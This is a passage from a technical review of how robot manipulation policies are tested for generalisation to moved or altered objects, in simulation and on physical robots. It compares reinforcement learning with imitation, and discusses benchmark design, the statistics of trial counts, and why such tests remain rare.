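Its developers tested out-of-distribution performance on three benchmarks. On ManiSkill, they reused the pick-and-place task of Liu and colleagues. With Flow-SDE, π0.5's score rose from 40.1 to 90.9 percent under training conditions, and from 31.2 to 54.5 percent with new positions. In a second placement test, apparently the one in which the object moves during the rollout, the score rose from 13.5 to 36.2 percent with Flow-SDE and reached 54.7 percent with Flow-Noise.

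These are large gains, but the generalisation gap widened. With new positions, the imitation-trained policy kept 78 percent of its success rate under training conditions, while the RL-trained policy kept 60 percent, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The developers argue that RL's proportional gains are similar in and out of distribution, which they take as a sign of general skill. For Flow-SDE, the scores work out to a gain of 127 percent under training conditions and an average of 87 percent under changed ones, so much but not all of the gain carried over.

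The imitation-trained baseline was also weak. It was trained for only 1,000 steps and succeeded 40 percent of the time under training conditions, about half the rate of the supervised policies in the other two studies of this task. RL's gains might have looked smaller against a fully trained baseline.

In the CALVIN test, π0.5 completed 79.1 percent of five-task chains in scene D after RL in scenes A, B and C, up from 61.3 percent. The drawer, slider, switch and button are placed differently across the three training scenes, so this policy also trained with varied placement. Scene D changes textures, lighting and layout together, so the result shows transfer to a new scene but not how much of the gain comes from handling new placements better.

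On Meta-World, the policy practised 45 tasks and then attempted five others. Its success rose on the practised tasks, while its scores on the new ones fluctuated during training without a clear gain. The new tasks tested new goals, which are harder to handle than a familiar object in a new position. The developers conclude that RL refines how a policy acts but helps little with new objectives. After RL, the policy still had the skill on new tasks that it had gained from imitation.

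### Rewarding the right response to a change

Varied scenes expose a policy to more situations, but the task reward doesn't say which differences between them matter. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add this information to PPO. For each camera image o, their method makes two altered copies. In o_same, it removes extra objects and changes the background while keeping the robot, target and receptacle. In o_moved, it shifts or turns the target object and renders the scene again. The training loss becomes

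L = L_PPO + α · D(π(o), π(o_same)) − β · min(c, D(π(o), π(o_moved)))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy gives its actions the same probabilities in both images and grows as the probabilities differ more. The term with α penalises a policy whose actions change with the background. The term with β rewards a policy whose actions change when the target moves, up to a limit c that keeps training stable. The two terms correspond to the invariance and equivariance tests for recoloured and moved objects.

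Neither term would be enough alone. A policy that ignores its camera and replays one grasp would score perfectly on the invariance term, because its actions never change. The sensitivity term penalises that policy, but it rewards any difference in action, including a wrong one. The arm never carries out the actions chosen for the altered image, so the policy still has to learn the correct movement from the ordinary task reward.

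In ManiSkill, the method raised success over plain PPO by an average of 16.6 percentage points for π0.5 and 9.1 for OpenVLA, in tests with new distractors, textures, lighting, viewpoints and target poses. Training with the invariance term, which used only distractors and backgrounds, also helped when the target's pose or the lighting changed. Adding the sensitivity term made policies more tolerant of irrelevant changes. These results show that two policies trained with the same RL algorithm can generalise quite differently, depending on how the training signal treats a change. The averages combine all the tested changes, so they do not show how much the method helps with moved targets specifically.

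### Is it the algorithm or the placement of objects in training?

The results may conflict because the gain depends on whether training scenes vary in placement, rather than on the choice between RL and imitation. Chen and colleagues' work fits this explanation well. The table shows success with swapped objects, averaged over the four LIBERO-PRO suites.

| Layouts | Imitation | Imitation, then RL in the same layouts |
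|---|---|---|
| LIBERO's original layouts | 34 percent | 34 percent |
| Original, mirrored and shifted layouts | 57 percent | Not tested |

Varying the layouts improved imitation by 23 points without RL. Adding RL without varying the layouts gave no improvement. The effect of varied layouts on imitation also appeared on the physical robot.

However, the explanation understates the algorithm's effect. In the pick-and-place studies, both methods trained on varied object positions, yet PPO did far better when the arm started in a new pose or the object moved. Varied placement seems to teach a policy to look for the object, and RL seems to add the ability to correct a movement that is going wrong.

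No single comparison settles this, because the studies of Liu and Chen differ in much more than placement:

- **Starting policy.** Liu and colleagues started PPO from a lightly trained policy, and Chen and colleagues from one that had nearly mastered the task. The reproduction found that this alone can change the result on the execution tests.
- **Trained parts.** Liu and colleagues adapted the whole network, while the usual *π_RL* recipe leaves the vision and language part frozen.
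- **Kind of move.** The new-position test in the pick-and-place task has one object on the table, so the policy never has to choose. LIBERO-PRO swaps two objects, and π0.5 was already much better at following a shifted target than at choosing correctly after a swap.
- **Model.** One study used OpenVLA and the other π0.5.

Scores for a finished model are even harder to interpret. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model trained in four stages: learning actions from text alone, adding images, supervised fine-tuning, and RL on task success. The model scores 97.9 percent on LIBERO and 87.2 percent on the harder version of RoboTwin. We can't tell from these scores how much RL contributed, because the model had already gone through the other three stages and trained on a large, varied dataset.

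The most informative experiment would fill the empty cell in the table above. Researchers would run the same PPO stage on two copies of one imitation-trained policy, one in LIBERO's original layouts and the other with objects at random positions after every reset. Two more copies would continue with imitation, using demonstrations from the same two sets of layouts and the same number of robot steps as the PPO runs. Training would update the same parts of the network in all four copies.

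The test would need to score two kinds of placement change separately. Placing objects in a region of the table that no training layout uses would test whether the policy can reach somewhere new, and swapping pairs of familiar objects would test whether it picks the right one. If placement variety alone explains generalisation, RL and imitation should score alike within each set of layouts. If RL also contributes, it should score higher when the layouts vary, even against an imitation-trained policy with the same success rate in training. Repeating the experiment from a lightly trained policy would show whether extensive imitation beforehand makes a memorised reach harder to unlearn.

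## How are moved and altered objects tested on physical robots?

A test on a physical robot has the same steps as a test in a simulator, but people do most of the work. They choose the objects' positions, put the objects back after each attempt, keep the rest of the scene unchanged and decide whether the robot succeeded. Any of these steps can change something the researchers did not mean to test.

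### Placing objects, restoring the scene and judging success

One way to make policies comparable is to run them all on the same fixed list of positions, so that none gets an easier set. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) does this with ten placements for four imitation-trained policies on a low-cost arm, which has to put a green ball in a basket while two red balls lie on the table.

Light is harder to control. The researchers recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux but ran the main comparison in the room's ordinary light, which measured 117 to 394 lux. They chose the dimmer light to test robustness, so their main success rates also include any effect it had.

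In their STAR-Gen robot trials, Gao and colleagues regularly compared the live camera image with images from the training demonstrations and adjusted the scene when the two differed noticeably. They made some changes indirectly. For example, they used software to turn the sink red in each camera frame before the policy received it, and they raised the robot instead of lowering the table. These methods isolate the intended change, but a recoloured image may lack the reflections that a real red sink would cast on the objects in it.

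Researchers also need to define success before they start. In the green-ball task, an attempt succeeds if the ball is in the basket within 30 seconds, so it fails if the gripper is still holding the ball at that point. Gao and colleagues required the object to rest stably on its target after the robot let go, and knocking the plate over counted as a failure. A person judged each attempt and stopped it if the robot reached a dangerous or hopeless position.

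Whether a robot succeeded is easier to judge consistently than why it failed. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested one policy twice in dim light. The policy succeeded equally often both times, but the labels for its failures differed.

### TOTO: marked locations and unseen containers

*Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) describes TOTO, an early benchmark that tests familiar and new positions separately. Researchers train a policy on a public dataset of 2,898 recorded attempts and send it to a laboratory, where an engineer supervises its tests on a shared robot arm. The arm either scoops material from a bowl with a spoon or pours it from one cup into another.

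The training data for each task covers six container locations, which the team marked on a 60 by 110 cm workspace so that later testers could reuse them. The test uses three of those locations and three new ones, each with two unseen containers and one unseen material (mixed nuts for scooping, sweets for pouring). Testing three separately trained copies of each policy gives 18 attempts at familiar locations and 18 at new ones. The table gives success rates in percent over all 36 attempts.

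| Method | How it learns | Scooping | Pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitation | 83.3 | 72.2 |
| VINN | Reuses actions from the most similar recorded moments | 63.9 | 47.2 |
| IQL | Offline RL | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| Decision Transformer | Offline RL | 27.8 | 0.0 |

Offline RL learns from rewards recorded in a fixed dataset, without practice. It performed worse than imitation here, but the comparison is weak. With limited computing power, the team trained only two copies of IQL and one of Decision Transformer, and tested them repeatedly to reach 36 attempts. Scooping is also harder for a policy without memory, because the spoon is above the bowl both before and after the scoop. IQL had no memory, while the behaviour-cloning policy carried out 50 planned actions before using a new observation.

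The ranking of methods also depends on whether they are compared by reward, which is the weight of material moved in grams, or by success rate, which counts moving any amount as a success. VINN scooped more on average than behaviour cloning (7.89 against 7.42 grams) but succeeded less often.

VINN did best at the familiar locations and poorly at the new ones, as we would expect of a method that reuses stored movements. The other three methods also did somewhat worse at new locations. In a separate comparison of image networks for behaviour cloning, the two trained on TOTO's own images scooped as well at new locations as at familiar ones, or slightly better.

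TOTO cannot measure the effect of new containers in the same way because it has no score with familiar containers to compare against. Every test uses unseen containers and an unseen material.

### STAR-Gen's robot trials

Gao and colleagues ran more than 1,600 robot trials, covering 14 of STAR-Gen's 22 axes. Their main benchmark has four tasks at a sink: putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, turning a pot upright and putting a plate in the sink. They fine-tuned three imitation-trained VLAs on 10 or 50 demonstrations per task, with the objects in nearly the same position every time. Each model attempted each original task and each of 55 altered versions five times.

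The table adds up the successes of the three models for the changes most relevant here.

| Change | Successes | Success in percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 of 60 | 85 |
| New plate colour | 31 of 45 | 69 |
| Lower table | 37 of 60 | 62 |
| New sink colour or extra objects | 69 of 120 | 58 |
| Moved object | 63 of 120 | 53 |
| Object with a new size or shape | 14 of 60 | 23 |
| Different kind of object | 11 of 60 | 18 |
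| Moved camera | 8 of 60 | 13 |
| New action, such as rotating the knife | 3 of 30 | 10 |

The models did worst on new actions and next worst with moved cameras. Five of the eight successes with a moved camera came from one model, π0, on the knife task. Instructions that required general knowledge, such as a request for the object "the same color as a basketball", were almost as hard, with 9 successes in 60 attempts.

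Gao and colleagues advise researchers to prioritise changes that require new movements over purely visual ones other than camera position. In their trials, policies generally handled visual changes better. They suspect that a VLA's earlier training on ordinary images and text makes it tolerant of new appearances but teaches it little about new movements.

The counts support this advice for new shapes and new actions, but only weakly for moved objects. Together, the three models succeeded in 63 of 120 attempts with moved objects and 69 of 120 with a new sink colour or extra objects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of them, OpenVLA, succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts in both cases.

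The average for moved objects also combines very different results. The models succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts when the carrot started in the sink, about the same as when it started in its usual place. When the pot stood further left, they succeeded in only 3 of 15, compared with 13 of 15 when it stood in its usual place. One possible reason is that some of the new positions resembled ones in Bridge V2, a large public dataset that all three models had already trained on and that includes demonstrations at a similar sink.

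More varied training data helped with changes that affect both the image and the movement. A version of OpenVLA trained on a much larger mixture of robot data averaged 48 percent on these changes, compared with 22 percent for the version trained only on Bridge V2. It was not significantly better with moved cameras or new shapes.

Success with one change that affects both the image and the movement is a poor predictor of success with another. Across models, the correlation between results on different axes of this kind averaged only 0.36, compared with 0.84 for visual axes. Testing only moved objects therefore reveals little about how a policy will perform with a lower table or a thinner pot.

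### Gemini Robotics: visual and action generalisation

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested its vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics, on a two-armed robot. The test had 85 task conditions: 17 within the training distribution, 24 for visual generalisation, 24 for changed instructions and 20 for action generalisation.

To check visual generalisation, the testers added new objects, covered the wooden table with a blue and white cloth, or changed the lighting. To check action generalisation, they put objects in positions outside the training range or swapped the target for another of the same kind. For example, the robot folded a size S dress in training and had to fold sizes M and XS in the test.

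The testers ran the models back to back in random order on every trial, to keep gradual changes in the robot or the room from favouring one model. They gave partial credit as well as counting successes. When the task was to put grapes in the right-hand compartment of a box, a robot scored 1 for the correct compartment, 0.5 for the wrong one and 0.25 for picking up the grapes without placing them.

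Gemini Robotics outscored both competitors, a version of π0 and a diffusion policy trained on the same data, on all three kinds of change. It also made some progress where they failed almost completely, for example with instructions in Spanish. Every model had learned by imitation, so these results do not show whether RL generalises.

The action category covers more than placement, since a replacement object may differ in colour, shape or size. Gao and colleagues later re-sorted the same 85 conditions into STAR-Gen's axes, which separate new positions from new shapes. In their 390 trials, a related Google model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, consistently outperformed the same two kinds of competitor.

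### Changing one factor at a time

By late 2026, several groups were reporting separate results for each change. *RoboSynChallenge* (2026), a benchmark for dexterous manipulation, changes one factor and keeps the others fixed:

- **Background:** a wood, blue fabric or yellow grid texture on the table.
- **Lighting:** three light positions with different colours.
- **Objects:** familiar and unseen examples of the same category.
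- **Clutter:** two, four or eight irrelevant objects.
- **Position:** unseen places within a three-by-three grid.

If a policy's success rate drops only in the last of these tests, placement is the likely cause. However, the grid limits that test to a small, known area, so it doesn't measure success on the rest of the table.

A study can also vary placement without measuring its effect. In *GenPA* (2026), a robot unplugs a connector from one hub and plugs it into another. The arm's starting point varies within a box of 5 by 10 by 10 cm, and the connector starts in different ports. Each policy makes 50 attempts in the normal scene, 50 with added objects and 50 with the room lights off. Placement varies in the same way in all three conditions, so the results show how clutter and darkness affect a policy, but not how well it works from unfamiliar positions.

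*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* reports a careful test of one visual factor, lighting. The researchers lowered the light on the workspace from 519 to 45 lux and ran four imitation-trained policies on the same ten placements under both conditions, for a total of 80 attempts. No policy's score changed by more than one success out of ten. The cameras adjusted to the darkness, which presumably hid much of the change from the policies.

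Ten attempts per condition leave a lot of doubt about any one policy. For Diffusion Policy, which succeeded one more time in the dark, the 95 percent interval for the change ran from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 45. The estimated probability of an average drop of 20 points or more across all four policies is 2.4 percent.

Changing one factor at a time can miss combinations that are harder than the individual changes, as the Distracting Control Suite showed in simulation. *WorldAug* (2026) addresses this by varying target position and clutter together. The testers place each of eight target objects alone on the table and then among the other 11 objects in the set, with the target in either a fixed place or varied places. Each of these four conditions gets three attempts per target, or 24 in total. This can reveal a policy that fails only when the target is both moved and surrounded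 by other objects.

Many papers still average results across different kinds of change. *WLA³* (2026) reports that its model succeeds in 81.9 percent of attempts on six real tasks under unseen placement, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 points more than π0.5. That lead could come from any of the three changes. *WING* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of its model and gives one generalisation score for each. The best version succeeds 72.5 percent of the time in the standard physical setting and 45 percent in the generalisation setting, although its average on LIBERO is almost 99 percent.

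### Reinforcement learning on the robot itself

When a robot learns by RL on hardware, resets set up training attempts as well as tests, so the area in which people or machines put the object back determines the range of positions the policy practises.

Training on physical robots tends to keep objects within a small area, because failures take time to clean up. When Zhou and colleagues collected TOTO's data, failed pours needed so much tidying that people demonstrated nearly all the pouring attempts by remote control instead of letting policies try. A policy that learns by trial and error has to fail many times, so its trainers have good reason to choose a task that is easy to reset and to put the object back in roughly the same place.

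Dong and colleagues' perfect scores on real robots, described earlier, came after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. To interpret such a score, a reader needs to know how far apart the starting positions were and how well the policy did on positions and objects it had not practised.

Covering more positions need not take much extra practice. If one attempt lasts 20 seconds, 19.1 minutes is about 57 attempts. If the object were placed at random in a 20 cm square each time, a new position in the square would typically be about 1.3 cm from the nearest practised one. However, all 57 attempts might still use one object under one light, so the practice could include almost no variation in appearance. Someone would also have to move the object each time, which would add to the 19.1 minutes.

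*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) gives the kind of separate scores that would help, though probably from simulation, since its task names match LIBERO's Long suite. The researchers trained a policy on one demonstration per task, improved it with RL, and compared it with a policy that had imitated 50 demonstrations. They tested both with the objects moved by three different distances. The table gives average success rates for the smallest shift.

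| Policy | Success with objects moved 5 cm |
|---|---|
| Imitation, one demonstration | 10.4 percent |
| Imitation of one demonstration, then RL | 63.6 percent |
| Imitation, 50 demonstrations | 79.3 percent |

RL made the policy much better at handling small shifts, but on average it did not make up for the missing demonstrations. The gap was wider at larger distances, which the researchers attribute to the smaller range of situations the RL policy had experienced. RL did better than imitation of 50 demonstrations on one task, putting a black bowl in a drawer, where it succeeded 88.7 percent of the time compared with 59.3 percent.

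On a task with a book, the RL policy succeeded 98.7 percent of the time with the object it was trained on, but 2.0 percent of the time with one from a different category.

These results suggest that a policy can score highly after RL while handling moved objects only moderately well and new objects hardly at all, though the evidence comes from few tasks. TOTO tests held-out positions on a physical robot, but its RL policies learned from recorded data, without practising on a physical robot.

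### Shared robots and distributed tests

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare when their robots, tables and objects differ. TOTO solves this by running every policy on the same robot. Results take about 12 hours, and the user receives a video and scores but no detailed data, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the test. The number of robots and the engineer's time limit how many tests can be run.

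RoboArena, a 2025 project, spreads evaluation across several institutions. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, describe it as standardising the robot. The same policy can then run unchanged under the conditions of more than one laboratory, but the results cannot show how well it would work on a different robot.

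*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) standardises the task and lets each group use its own robot. It sends participants identical sets of objects, or files for 3D-printing them. In its test of grasping from clutter, a central server sends a layout of five objects at the start of the attempt. The software overlays the layout's outline on the camera view, and a person moves the real objects until they match it.

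To prevent cheating, the server registers every attempt as soon as it begins and limits how many each group may make. The group must show a one-time code to the camera, and the group's software sends digital fingerprints of randomly chosen video frames while the robot works. Any later edit to the video would change the fingerprints. Judges then score every video by the same rules.

Teams receive the layout only when the test begins, so they cannot rehearse the exact positions. They know the 16 objects in advance, though, and can train on them as much as they like. The clutter test is therefore a much stronger test of placement than of appearance. So far ManipulationNet has only preliminary results, from systems built for individual tasks.

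### Drawing the scenes at random

Gläßer and colleagues propose fixing the distribution of scenes instead of the scenes themselves. In their example, a program uses a random seed to configure an IKEA KALLAX shelf with 12 compartments. It leaves half of them empty and fills the others with doors, drawers or other inserts from a pool of up to 82. Any laboratory can rebuild the shelf from its seed, but nobody needs to know the test shelves in advance. Procgen generates its levels in the same way, but people have to assemble the shelves by hand.

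Because some shelves are harder than others, the average over a few of them can be badly off. If a robot attempts each task J times on each of K shelves, the variance of its average score is

Var = (σ² + B/J) / K

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's true success rate across shelves, and B measures the luck in single attempts. Repeating a task on the same shelf reduces only the effect of luck, so testing on more shelves is needed to average out the differences between shelves.

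Two laboratories tested a Stretch 3 and a Spot in 568 attempts at opening doors and drawers. The robots ran software with separate parts for finding handles, moving and pulling, so the study compares whole systems rather than RL policies. Spot opened 71 percent of the doors and 88 percent of the drawers, while Stretch opened 18 and 64 percent. The ranking could reverse when the researchers looked at only a few shelves at a time. Spot opened 65 percent of the drawers on one subset, while Stretch opened 71 percent on another.

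Small differences are expensive to detect. The door results imply a combined variance, σ² + B/J, of about 0.058. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, with a 10 percent risk of a false alarm, each robot would need

K ≈ 2 × 2.49² × 0.058 / 0.10² ≈ 72 shelves

where 2.49 is the constant for those two error rates. If both robots faced the same shelves, differences in difficulty would cancel out, and about 13 would be enough. Teams that know the shared shelves in advance could tune their systems to them, so Gläßer and colleagues suggest sharing only some. One experimenter needed three days for about 150 attempts with Spot, which used far fewer than 72 shelves.

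One researcher rebuilt the study's shared shelves in both laboratories, so we do not know how closely two independent teams would reproduce them. The system also relies on participants to report their successes honestly.

A random shelf is also a limited test of novelty, because anyone can use the generator. A team can train on thousands of simulated shelves from the same distribution, so the test shelves are only new samples from the training range. A policy could learn to rely on a regularity that holds on every generated shelf, as with the coin in CoinRun, and no new seed would expose this. Each seed also changes position and type together, as in Procgen. Keeping some inserts and some compartments out of the public generator, and scoring them separately, would make the shelf a test of altered objects and new positions.

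## How rare are these tests, and why?

Researchers often move or alter something when they test a robot policy, but they much less often score each change separately, with enough attempts to measure its effect. Most published scores still come from a standard test with scenes close to the training scenes.

### What the counts show

No survey covers the whole field, so the evidence comes from several partial counts. These tests look most common in a table by Gao and colleagues, which checks 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policies against 17 of STAR-Gen's 22 axes. Twelve of the 15 move objects, ten change the colour of an object involved in the task, and six move the camera. None covers more than ten of the 17 axes.

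These works set out to measure generalisation, so ordinary papers probably test it less thoroughly. A tick in the table also means only that a work considers a change in some form. CALVIN has a tick for object positions, although its official test always starts the blocks at the same poses. The paper on RT-2, one of Google's VLAs, groups many of the changes that affect both the image and the movement under "Behavior Generalization", which makes it hard to isolate the effect of placement.

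*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands that learn to grasp, turn or use objects, gives a less favourable picture. About half of the papers train policies by RL in simulation.

| What the paper reports | Papers, out of 113 |
|---|---|
| A definition of success | 98 |
| An experiment on a real robot | 89 |
| The number of real attempts | 70 |
| The number of unseen test objects | 40 |
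| More than ten unseen test objects | About 20 |

Of the 89 papers with a real robot, 19 do not report how many times the robot was run. Unseen objects usually differ from the training objects in shape and appearance. The survey has no matching count for unseen positions. Abuelsamen treats all these figures as lower bounds, because an overlooked number looks the same in the survey as an unreported one.

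When papers report the number of attempts per condition, it is most often ten. About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onwards give some count, up from three fifths of earlier papers, but the number of attempts has not grown.

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found much the same for VLAs. In 13 papers from 2023 to 2025, researchers typically ran 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none gave a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fits the observed result. A Toyota Research Institute study, which Arkhangelskiy lists separately, ran 50 real attempts per condition and reported the uncertainty. *PhAIL* is a physical benchmark with unusually thorough statistics, but it tests only four kinds of object, and its policies trained on all four.

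The best count for simulation comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found 551 papers that had reported LIBERO results by 21 May 2026, including 79 from March 2026 alone. They did not count papers that report LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus, the two best-known altered versions of LIBERO. A rough substitute is Wizwand's automatically compiled ranking, *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)*, which listed six methods in mid-2026. The list is incomplete, since Singh and Kanjilal, Xu and colleagues and several others also report LIBERO-PRO scores. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be 60 methods, or about one for every nine papers with standard LIBERO results.

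Most models also have results on very few benchmarks. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, had an AI agent extract scores from 1,704 papers, and a person reviewed every entry. Of more than 509 models, 81 percent had results on only one of the 17 benchmarks they track, and 6 percent had results on three or more. Any model with scores on both LIBERO and another tracked benchmark, altered or not, must be among the 19 percent with results on at least two. The count leaves out altered suites outside those 17, so it is only indirect evidence of how rare these tests are.

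Authors mostly choose the same few benchmarks. *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026* (Reuss, 2025) reviewed submissions to a major machine learning conference. The number with the keyword "Vision-Language-Action" had risen from 9 to 164 in a year. About 90 percent of the papers discussed in the review test on LIBERO, SimplerEnv or CALVIN.

### Where the tests are no longer rare

By 2026, altered versions of LIBERO had become a research topic of their own. Fei and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In July, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented *LIBERO-X* at Robotics: Science and Systems, arguing that existing benchmarks still fail to capture complex scene changes. Half of RoboTwin 2.0's standard test uses randomised scenes, so anyone who reports the full benchmark also reports results on those scenes.

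Some papers on physical robots now also test policies in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026) divides the training area into four quadrants. For each of three objects, it tests each policy in 20 attempts with starting positions inside the quadrants and 10 with positions outside them, for a total of 90 attempts per policy. The object's angle varied at random in both cases, so the comparison isolates position fairly well.

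Other papers change several things at once. *EgoVerse* (2026) tests each task 20 times in familiar layouts and 20 times with unseen objects and environments. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) describes a robot that places bottles on shelves. Its out-of-distribution test combines new positions, including two new shelf heights, with unseen types of bottle, and uses a different cabinet for some of them. A lower score in either test could come from the object, its position or the surroundings.

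### What a thorough test costs

Suppose a researcher wants to vary six factors: the object's position, colour and size, the lighting, the background and the camera. Each factor has five levels, one of which is the familiar one from training, and each condition gets 20 attempts. Changing one factor at a time takes

1 + 6 × 4 = 25 conditions, or 25 × 20 = 500 attempts

Testing every combination takes

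5⁶ = 15,625 conditions, or 15,625 × 20 = 312,500 attempts

The table compares testing time on a physical robot, at two minutes per attempt including the reset, with testing time in a simulator. The simulator's speed comes from Choi and colleagues, who ran 50 copies of LIBERO in parallel and finished 2,000 rollouts in about 18 minutes, compared with 14 hours when run one after another.

| Design | Conditions | Attempts | Physical robot | Simulator |
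|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 25 | 500 | 17 hours | 5 minutes |
| Up to two changes at once | 265 | 5,300 | 177 hours | 48 minutes |
| Every combination | 15,625 | 312,500 | 434 days | 2 days |

These figures are for one policy and one task, and the 434 days assume that the robot never stops. Few laboratories could spare the robot time for even the middle row for every policy they want to compare.

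A compromise that needs less testing is to choose the levels of all six factors at random for each of 500 attempts. Each level of each factor then appears in about 100 attempts instead of 20, across many combinations. But a policy that fails whenever the camera moves will fail in most attempts, which can hide how well it copes with a moved object.

Twenty attempts are also few. The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a success rate. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, its limits are

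[2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / [2(n + z²)]

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, then p = 0.8 and the limits are

(32 + 3.84 ± 1.96 × √(12.8 + 3.84)) / 47.68 = (35.84 ± 8.00) / 47.68

which gives 58 to 92 percent. With 8 successes in 10, the most common number of attempts in Abuelsamen's survey, the interval is 49 to 94 percent. Narrowing it to about five points either side takes around 380 attempts, according to Arkhangelskiy.

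If the same policy succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts after someone moves the object, its measured success rate drops by 20 points. But the new interval of 39 to 78 percent overlaps the old one, and a difference this size could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true fall from 80 to 60 percent takes about 80 attempts in each condition, for an 80 percent chance of finding it and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The 25 conditions of the smallest design would then need 2,000 attempts, or 67 hours.

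Detecting a collapse takes far fewer attempts. If the policy fails all 20 attempts with the moved object, the interval for its success rate is 0 to 16 percent, far below the original 58 to 92 percent. Twenty attempts would therefore have exposed the complete failures of OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO-PRO. Precise estimates take many attempts, which is a good reason not to measure every small effect but a weak reason to run no test at all.

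Repeated attempts with the same few unseen objects do not reliably show how well a policy handles unseen objects in general, because it may succeed much more often with some objects than with others. Abuelsamen calculates that a general claim about unseen objects needs about 93 objects to be accurate to within ten percentage points. Half of the 40 papers that report how many objects they tested used ten or fewer.

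### The work of resetting real scenes

Physical attempts need supervision and resets. Failures can also damage objects, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Tests on unfamiliar scenes tend to produce more failures, so they probably cost more per attempt than tests on familiar ones.

One evaluation that Abuelsamen cites compared a single general-purpose policy with its competitors and took more than 2,500 attempts and 100 hours of human labour at three institutions. AutoEval automates some of this work by resetting and scoring its own tests, and it completed about 850 attempts in 24 hours with three human interventions. However, it works with a simple gripper, records only success or failure, and does not vary the scene to test robustness.

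Labour explains why there are so few attempts better than it explains why so few of them place objects outside the training area. A person has to put the object back after each attempt anyway, and placing it outside the training area takes hardly any longer than placing it inside. *Human-to-Robot Transfer* used unfamiliar placements in 30 attempts, a third of the total in that test. Changing the lighting, the table or the camera takes more work, because someone also has to restore the original setup exactly afterwards.

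### Habit, and the need for a fixed scene

RL researchers inherited the practice of testing in the training environment from work on Atari games and simulated bodies. Whiteson and colleagues warned about this as evaluation overfitting, but several robot benchmarks continued it. Users can also turn a more demanding benchmark into this kind of test. LIBERO began as a test of lifelong learning, but Reuss estimates that 99 percent of the models with LIBERO scores train on the full dataset.

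Habit cannot be the whole explanation, because games researchers changed their habits. The Procgen benchmark has separated training levels from test levels since 2019. Robot researchers have a practical reason to be more cautious about changing their tests, because a published score can be compared with a new one only if both methods were tested in the same setup.

Choi and colleagues show that comparisons can easily go wrong even in simulation. When they fed X-VLA the wrong measurement of the arm's state, its LIBERO success rate fell from 97.8 to 42 percent. A different convention for describing rotations cut another policy's score on LIBERO's Long suite from 95 to 56 percent. The papers did not report these settings, and Choi and colleagues found them only by comparing intermediate values with those from the original code.

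Physical scenes change unintentionally. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements of the shirt. After someone reorganised the laboratory, they recreated the arrangements, and the policy failed all 8 attempts. If its success rate had still been 65 percent, the chance of eight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. In PhAIL's tests, moving the camera and a bin from the same side to opposite sides changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two best policies.

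The starting arrangement also affects the results. Two of the shirt-folding policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded 72 and 80 percent of the time overall. Both always succeeded from three of the five arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the researchers had tested each policy on a different mix of arrangements, they could have concluded that one was far better.

They therefore recommend matching the starting conditions with image overlays or marks on the table, and alternating between policies in one session without telling the evaluator which is running. They also ask authors to state whether the test conditions were meant to be in- or out-of-distribution, which takes one sentence.

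These are good reasons to use fixed scenes, but those scenes can differ from the training scenes. A benchmark can store a set of altered layouts and test every policy on them, as LIBERO-PRO does. The need for comparability explains why individual authors avoid inventing alterations that nobody else's policy has faced, but not why so few use the altered layouts that already exist.

### The reward for beating a known number

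A better explanation is that authors gain more from a score readers can interpret. Experienced readers know what a LIBERO result means. Reuss's rule of thumb is that a good model should score above 95 percent on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites and 90 to 95 percent on Long. A score of 55 percent on an altered suite looks poor beside these numbers, and few other policies have been tested on it to put the score in context.

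Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods until they lead on them, so new papers almost always claim a record. They also suggest that researchers who object to being required to report on a weak benchmark cite the Jiang audit, which found that most LIBERO records were not provably significant. This implies that some reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks.

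Researchers would have to cut other tests to make room for better ones. To compare two policies, Abuelsamen recommends 57 attempts per policy on one task, with both policies facing the same starting conditions, rather than 20 unmatched attempts on each of five tasks. The five-task design gives a longer table of results, and Abuelsamen sees no sign in the 113 papers that reviewers have begun to prefer the one-task design.

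This evidence is the judgement of researchers who know the field. None of these studies surveyed reviewers about what they reward or compared accepted papers with rejected ones. Major conferences have also published LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-X, which are entirely about altered scenes, so reviewers do accept such papers.

The same incentive could eventually make altered tests common. High scores on LIBERO-PRO are now a selling point for methods such as RageVLA and ASPIRE, and each new result gives the next author a score to beat. Authors could then tune their methods to LIBERO-PRO's particular swaps, which is a common problem with benchmarks.

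### Missing objects and disputed changes

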